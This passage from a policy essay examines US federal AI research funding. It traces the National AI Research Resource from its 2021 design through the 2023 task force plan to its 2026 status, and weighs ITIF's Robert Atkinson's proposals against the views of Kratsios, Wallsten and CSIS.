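A week later, two research institutes that study the social effects of technology asked the task force to reconsider the whole project. They argued, in comments summarised in the AI Now Institute's *Democratize AI?* (2021), that NAIRR could be built in the near future only by licensing infrastructure from the largest technology companies, so a programme meant to spread power over AI would strengthen the companies that already held it. The institutes also objected to the discrimination and environmental damage that large AI systems can cause, the privacy risks of sharing government data, and talk of a technological cold war. They wanted the task force to recommend a pause until it had resolved the privacy problems.

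Omaar and Castro's design partly answers the concern about corporate power. Universities could own machines, partnerships could outbid a large company, and nobody would have to join the cloud. XSEDE already shared supercomputers among academics, so renting from technology companies was not the only way to begin. But Omaar and Castro recommended buying cloud services from existing vendors, especially at the start, which is what AI Now feared. They also cited as a model Cambridge-1, a British research supercomputer that Nvidia owned. A university that owned its machine would probably still have to buy the chips from Nvidia or one of a few competitors.

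They had less to offer on the other objections. For security, they recommended hardware that prevents even system administrators from seeing the data. This would protect medical records from a curious employee, but it would not settle whether the government should share those records.

Omaar and Castro opposed any extra ethics requirements for AI research. They argued that similar questions arise in other fields and the same rules should apply to all. That argument is reasonable for problems such as fabricated results, but weaker for a system that gives researchers government data about people who never agreed to take part. Their own evidence also shows the general rules were working badly. In a 2017 review, NSF's inspector general found that 30 percent of the institutions examined had no formal plan for research ethics training when first contacted. Omaar and Castro wanted NSF to fix such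 failings for every field at once.

### The task force's plan and the pilot

The NAIRR Task Force published its plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, in January 2023. It asked for $2.6 billion over six years. Most of this, $2.25 billion, would buy computing, data and other resources, in instalments of $750 million every two years to keep the equipment up to date. An independent organisation would run NAIRR day to day for $55 million to $65 million a year, but a federal agency would oversee it and federal agencies would fund the computing. The task force also rejected Omaar and Castro's advice on ethics by calling for an ethics advisory board and a review of proposed research for risks to privacy and civil rights.

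NSF launched a pilot in January 2024, following an executive order by President Biden. The pilot relied heavily on donated computing and services. According to NSF, Nvidia committed $30 million in support, including $24 million of computing, and Microsoft committed $20 million in cloud credits. The Energy Department provided time on its Summit supercomputer. Some donors restricted their contributions to particular research topics. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for work on AI safety, evaluation and social effects, and Anthropic gave ten researchers access to its Claude model for climate change projects.

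AI Now was therefore largely right about where much of the computing would come from. It is harder to establish whether the pilot strengthened the companies that donated computing. Researchers who learn on one company's system may keep buying from it, but without the pilot many would have rented from the same companies or abandoned their projects.

### NAIRR in 2026

The pilot had supported more than 800 research projects by September 2026, when NSF announced a permanent operations centre. Bruch (2026) reported in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run the centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, under an award of $35 million over five years. That is $7 million a year, about an eighth of what the task force wanted for the operator. The number of projects shows that researchers want the service, but it doesn't measure how much of their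 work would have happened without it.

Congress provided $30 million for the pilot in fiscal year 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ, a budget news service. The task force's plan averaged about $433 million a year, more than fourteen times as much. The actual gap is somewhat smaller, because agencies and companies also contribute computing that the $30 million does not cover. In August 2026 NSF also announced a $100 million programme of state and regional computing hubs, run by partnerships of governments, universities, companies and charities. These hubs are the closest so far to the local machines Omaar and Castro proposed.

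The table compares their design with the task force's plan and the present programme.

| | 2021 design | 2023 plan | NAIRR in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who distributes federal money | Non-profit corporation | Federal agencies | NSF and other agencies |
| Who coordinates daily work | Corporation and member institutions | Independent operator | San Diego and Texas centres |
| Main sources of computing | Local machines and a research cloud | Providers funded by agencies | Federal machines and company gifts |
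| Federal money | No figure given | $2.6 billion over six years | $30 million for fiscal 2026 |

NAIRR has kept the idea of linking many different machines through one entry point, which Omaar and Castro shared with the task force, but has dropped their idea of an independent body with money to distribute. NSF's call for bids, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), ruled out paying the centre to buy research computers or to run competitions that choose and fund them. The centre coordinates resources that others supply, and NSF oversees the centre's work.

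Congress has not yet passed a law establishing NAIRR. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for the CREATE AI Act, which would do so. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), the text it considered, would let NSF choose a non-governmental operator and charge fees, as long as it kept a free tier. It would also require NSF to review NAIRR's resources for ethical and privacy concerns. The text specifies no funding amount, so Congress could pass it and leave NAIRR as small as it is now.

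Jay Obernolte, a Republican on the committee, was also working with the Democrat Lori Trahan on a broader draft, according to Roll Call (2026). It would put NAIRR into law, override many state AI laws and add safety provisions for the most advanced models. A member of Congress who wanted shared computing but also wanted states to keep their AI laws would have reason to vote both for and against it. The two questions are separate, and the Science Committee's own bill deals only with computing.

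### The broadcasting model after 2025

In July 2025 Congress cancelled the Corporation for Public Broadcasting's federal funding for the next two years, and within weeks the corporation announced that it would close. Congress had approved that money in advance, a practice meant to shield broadcasters from political pressure. A computing corporation modeled on it would have had an independent board, but Congress could still have cancelled its funding.

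Keeping NAIRR inside an agency does not guarantee its funding either. NSF requested $655 million for AI in its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), about a third less than the $965 million in its 2025 plan, though it said it would still move NAIRR beyond the pilot stage. NSF can at least shift money between programmes when one loses support, which a single-purpose corporation could not do. Computer time is also less likely to provoke political anger than what broadcasters put on air.

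Losing federal funding would have done less harm if universities had owned the computers. They could have kept running them, just as stations that lost their federal grants could keep broadcasting if listeners and sponsors gave enough. But the computers would have been out of date within about five years, and few universities could have afforded to replace them alone.

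## 2025 and 2026: budget cuts, China and a turn to applied research

NAIRR and federal AI research as a whole received far less than their planners wanted. From 2025, Atkinson also had to defend the rest of the science budget against deep cuts proposed by the president. Atkinson offered a bargain in which Congress would keep paying for research, and later pay much more, while scientists gave up some of their freedom to choose what they study.

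### The $32 billion target

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, urged the government to double its non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. The commission, which Congress had created in 2018, also wanted total federal R&D spending to reach at least 1 percent of GDP (Peterson, 2021, *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative*).

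*Innovation Lightbulb*, a series from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts federal AI investment at about $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, far below the $16 billion in the commission's schedule. Even $3.3 billion is probably too high, because it matches what the president requested. The official table from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, shows $3.1 billion for 2023 and $3.0 billion enacted for 2024. The label "non-defence" is also loose, since the core AI funding for 2025 in Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* includes $314 million for DARPA and $233 million for other parts of the Defense Department. For 2026 the president requested $2.8 billion, according to NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), less than a tenth of the commission's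 target for that year.

Private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024, about thirty times what the government spent on AI research. The private figure covers much more than research, so the two amounts aren't directly comparable.

Missing the target is weaker evidence of neglect than it seems, because annual doubling was an ambition rather than a count of fundable proposals like New's in 2018. It would also have been very hard for the supply of scientists to keep up with five doublings in a row, which was the reason Atkinson gave in 2019 for increasing funding gradually.

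### The 2025 cuts and what they might cost

In May 2025 the Trump administration asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by $4.9 billion, to $3.9 billion, but to maintain funding for AI and quantum technology, according to Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025). Another *Innovation Lightbulb* from CSIS put the proposed cut at 22 percent for all federal R&D and 36 percent for R&D outside defence. As in 2020, the president sought to protect AI while cutting other sciences, but the proposed cuts were much larger this time.

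Atkinson responded in a speech at George Washington University, which he published in June as ITIF's *US Science Policy at a Crossroads* (2025). He wrote that the country needed a strong federal research system more than ever. He also blamed universities for part of their trouble, accusing them of putting diversity goals ahead of merit. He proposed a "grand bargain" in which the government would leave science funding intact and researchers would serve national goals, above all competition with China. The favoured fields would include computer science, physics, engineering and the life sciences.

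Atkinson doubted that universities would accept the bargain. The other side might also fail to keep its part, since he wrote that Trump's supporters would probably want to shrink federal science even if the budget were balanced. Scientists could then change their priorities and still lose the money.

In September, ITIF's *How Reducing Federal R&D Reduces GDP Growth* (2025), by research assistant Meghan Ostertag, estimated what such cuts would cost. Ostertag thanked Atkinson for his feedback. She compared a 20 percent cut, about $41 billion a year, with three alternatives. The table gives totals for 2026 to 2035 in 2024 dollars.

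| Alternative to the cut | Spending saved | GDP lost | Tax revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same spending as in 2025 | $407 billion | $717 billion | $179 billion |
| Same share of GDP as in 2025 | $620 billion | About $1 trillion | $249 billion |
| Growth at China's pace | $985 billion | Nearly $1.5 trillion | $366 billion |

Ostertag treated past R&D as a stock of knowledge worth $12.5 trillion, which loses 15 percent of its value each year. Cutting $40.7 billion in 2026 would shrink the stock by 0.33 percent. She multiplied that by 0.23, the Coe and Helpman estimate that Atkinson had used in 2019, and got a GDP loss of $23.1 billion. In 2027, $19.6 billion of that loss would remain, and the second year's cut would add $22 billion. The losses would keep building up until 2035.

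The result depends heavily on timing, because in this model GDP falls in the same year as the cut. Atkinson's 2019 report allowed five years for research to affect productivity. By a rough calculation, adding that delay and changing nothing else reduces the middle row's loss by 2035 from $1 trillion to about $300 billion. That is less than the $620 billion saved, though the losses would continue after 2035.

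Another assumption probably makes the estimate too low. If knowledge lost 15 percent of its value each year, maintaining a $12.5 trillion stock would take almost $1.9 trillion of new R&D a year, about twice what the country spends. The true stock would therefore have to be smaller, and the same cut would remove a larger share of it.

By ITIF's figures, the cuts could still save the government money. In the middle row, lost taxes cancel only 40 percent of the savings. But IMPA, an economic research institute at American University, estimated that a 25 percent cut would eventually lower annual federal revenue by about 4.3 percent. With revenue of roughly $5 trillion a year, the government would lose about four times what it saved. Both analyses find that cutting research makes the country poorer, but they differ too much to settle whether it would also increase the deficit.

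Congress rejected most of the 2026 cuts. NSF lost $310 million, or 3 percent, and all five main research agencies received more than the president had requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*. The administration proposed cuts again in April 2026. Its 2027 budget request included a $5 billion cut to the National Institutes of Health and $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers at two national laboratories, R&D World reported.

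### Regulation after ChatGPT

Atkinson's colleagues applied his innovation principle to the new chatbots. In March 2023 the Center for Data Innovation urged people to "accelerate, don't pause" AI in ITIF's *The Sky Is Not Falling* (2023). In May, Castro advised waiting until the public panic had subsided before passing new laws aimed at generative AI, in ITIF's *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the "Height of Hysteria"* (2023).

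David Moschella, a non-resident fellow at ITIF, made the fullest argument in *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism* (2023). He was responding to a statement by leading AI researchers that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Moschella wanted governments to first check how well existing laws on health care, finance and privacy dealt with AI. He accepted that audits and review boards might help, and expected experience to show where stricter rules were needed. He also predicted that machines would not surpass general human intelligence "for a very long time, if ever".

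Waiting for experience before regulating AI makes sense when nobody knows which problems will be serious, but someone has to collect the evidence. Federal research can do that, and NITRD lists security and evaluation methods among its AI priorities. Regulators who plan to wait therefore have an extra reason to want public AI research.

ITIF did not make this connection when the administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. In *President Trump's AI Action Plan Meets the Moment*, Omaar praised the plan's support for infrastructure, exports and the removal of "regulatory frictions", but did not mention research funding. The libertarian magazine Reason also welcomed the plan's attempt to stop states from enforcing AI rules, but it did not share Atkinson's view of public spending. It attacked the plan's industrial spending, arguing that federal subsidies crowd out private money.

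### The 2026 proposals

In June 2026 Atkinson asked for at least $90 billion a year more in federal research funding, over twice the increase he had wanted in 2019. Funding would rise over five years from $189 billion to $282 billion, or just over 1 percent of GDP. Atkinson's *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 5* (2026) would reserve all the new money for what ITIF calls national economic power industries, the advanced industries whose loss would give China leverage over the United States. The category excludes furniture and toys but includes semiconductors, drugs and advanced software, along with industries such as carmaking whose skills and suppliers support the others.

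The purpose of the money had changed since 2019, when Atkinson wanted research that raised productivity anywhere in the economy. Under the 2026 plan, AI for designing chips would have a much stronger claim to funding than AI for assessing insurance applications, even if both raised American incomes equally. Omaar and Castro had illustrated the same choice in 2021 with their example of construction and manufacturing researchers, and Atkinson now firmly favored manufacturing.

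He also wanted most of the new money to go to large, specialised centres that worked closely with industry and would receive at least ten years of funding if they performed well. He proposed a "civilian DARPA" that would invest alongside companies and receive at least $20 billion a year by its fifth year.

On July 21 Atkinson presented a shorter version to a Senate subcommittee. He told the senators to abandon "investigator-led basic research", the system in which scientists propose their own questions and agencies fund the best proposals. He traced it to Vannevar Bush, who advised Franklin Roosevelt on science and whose 1945 report led to the creation of NSF. Atkinson thought the system had worked while the United States dominated both science and manufacturing. But in 2024 China produced 17.8 percent of the world's AI publications and the United States 7.3 percent. The United States still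 narrowly led China, 46 to 41, in the most highly cited AI papers.

Atkinson suggested tying any new money to applied research in the power industries. He wanted engineering's share of federal research funding to rise from about 15 percent to at least 30 percent. He also supported the administration's proposal to close NSF's directorate for the social, behavioural and economic sciences, as long as the savings went to fields such as engineering, biology and computer science.

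Atkinson asked Congress to deny federal research money to universities that accept Chinese research funding. He opposed a general ban on Chinese students, citing a study in which 87 of 100 Chinese AI researchers who were studying in the United States in 2019 were still there in 2025.

He also proposed a 40 percent tax credit, down from 50 percent in his June report, for businesses that fund research at universities and federal laboratories. A company that gave a university $1 million would get $400,000 back, so it could gain from funding a project worth only $700,000 to it. This fits the spillover argument well, but the government would also pay the same credit on projects the company would have funded anyway. Industry funds only about 6 percent of university research, so this waste would be limited at first.

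The evidence for his proposal to reward universities for attracting industry money is weaker. He reported correlations across states of 0.14 to 0.28 between industry's share of university research and measures such as venture capital and high-tech jobs. Even the highest correlation accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation between states, and a thriving technology industry could easily raise both industry's share and the other measures.

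### Spillovers to other countries

Atkinson preferred applied research because, he told the senators, most of the benefits of a country's basic research go to other countries. He concluded that a country concerned with its own welfare should do more applied research and rely on others for basic results. He thought China already did this by reading American journals and sending students to American universities.

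This is in tension with his spillover argument for public funding. In his June report, Atkinson explained that applied research is easier to patent or keep secret. That helps keep its benefits in the country, but it also helps the company that did the work keep them, so the company has more reason to pay for it. A project that does better on his national test may therefore have a weaker case for a subsidy.

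Atkinson compared the shares of research benefits that stay in the country, but he needed to compare the amounts. Basic research can be the better investment for Americans even if most of its benefits go abroad. Suppose a $10 million basic project produces $40 million in benefits, of which 60 percent go abroad. Americans get the remaining $16 million. If a $10 million applied project produces $15 million in benefits and 80 percent stay in the country, Americans get $12 million.

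His argument is strongest for research that is too general for one company to own but hard to learn from a journal article. Chipmakers that share a test facility, for example, learn from its engineers and suppliers, while a rival on another continent learns much less. Joint research centres suit this kind of work, though it's doubtful that there is enough of it to spend $90 billion a year on.

Atkinson could also argue that China's gains are America's losses, which would be a good reason to guard research with military uses but a poor reason to avoid basic research on, say, software that reads medical scans. His figures also suggest that American researchers can learn plenty in return from China, which publishes more than twice as many AI papers. He complained in June that China restricts foreigners' access to its publications, which would reduce but not eliminate that benefit.

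### The White House report

On the day of the hearing, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, published his own plan for replacing Bush's system in *Science* (Kratsios 2026). He agreed with Atkinson that discoveries do not simply move from basic research to applied research and then to products. He too wanted the government to set national goals, support research consortia and make sure that American discoveries led to American factories.

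But Kratsios put the individual scientist first. He wanted portable fellowships, long grants for the best researchers, and "golden tickets" that would let a single reviewer back an unusual proposal. He measured success by whether scientists could pursue questions they cannot pursue now. Atkinson wanted to move money from individual awards to large centres and let industry influence what the centres studied. Kratsios also quoted Bush's warning that industry progresses slowly in a country that relies on others for basic science, which is almost the opposite of Atkinson's advice.

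For AI, the better approach depends on what is limiting research. A large centre can buy computers and employ engineers that a single professor could not afford, but it is less likely to help a researcher whose idea the experts think is wrong. Kratsios would fund some new research organisations as well as individuals, which seems safer than giving nearly all new money to one kind of institution.

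### Do companies already pay for enough AI research?

In the Technology Policy Institute's *Want AI Leadership?*, Scott Wallsten, the economist who runs the institute, wrote that it was unclear why the government needed to add to the more than $300 billion that technology companies were expected to spend on AI in 2025. That sum is about a hundred times the federal AI research budget, though much of it buys chips and data centres. Wallsten supported public money for work that companies neglect, provided it did not take money from other sciences.

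He pointed out that those other sciences have contributed a lot to AI. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, goes back to B. F. Skinner's experiments on animals, and Paul Werbos developed an important method for training neural networks while doing economic research. These examples count against Atkinson's plan to take money from the behavioural and economic sciences and give some of it to computer science. They show how hard it is to predict which fields will matter to AI, though they don't show that extra funding would do more good in psychology.

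In his 2025 speech Atkinson quoted the Heritage Foundation, which argues that government technology programmes crowd out private investment, and the Mercatus Center, which suggested that less federal R&D should be good for technical progress. He replied that public research complements private research and leads companies to do more research of their own. He cited a review by the economists Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson of more than 60 articles. They knew of no systematic quantitative study that had found that public science had a negative effect.

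That review is about the life sciences, as Atkinson made clear in his 2026 testimony but not in the speech. The passage he quoted is also mainly about the high return on public science, and research can have a high return even if a company would otherwise have paid for it. In medicine, university scientists often find the cause of a disease and companies then develop the drug. The division is less clear in AI, where companies do much of the fundamental work. Kratsios noted that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from a corporate laboratory, and that business funding of basic research in all fields now rivals the federal government's.

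CSIS also said that public and private AI research complement each other, and pointed to the decades of federal grants behind machine learning and neural networks. This history shows that public money was valuable when few companies were interested, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of another billion dollars now. Neither CSIS nor Atkinson cited a study that measures how federal AI grants change what companies spend. Atkinson's 2019 figures were averages across many programmes and may not apply to AI in 2026, which is far from a typical field.

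The case for federal AI research is therefore strongest where companies have little to gain. CSIS cited privacy, cybersecurity and interpretability (the study of how AI models arrive at their answers) as examples. AI companies do some of this work because customers want products they can trust. But a method for finding hidden flaws in models would also protect people who never paid for it, and competitors could copy it.

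In 2016, Atkinson asked for public money for research of this kind, to make AI safer and more transparent. His 2026 testimony contains no proposal aimed at it, and his preference for projects that companies will help pay for would tend to exclude it. If a privacy method cost $1 million to develop and was worth only $100,000 to any one company, a 40 percent tax credit would not persuade a company to fund it, but an ordinary research grant could cover the work.
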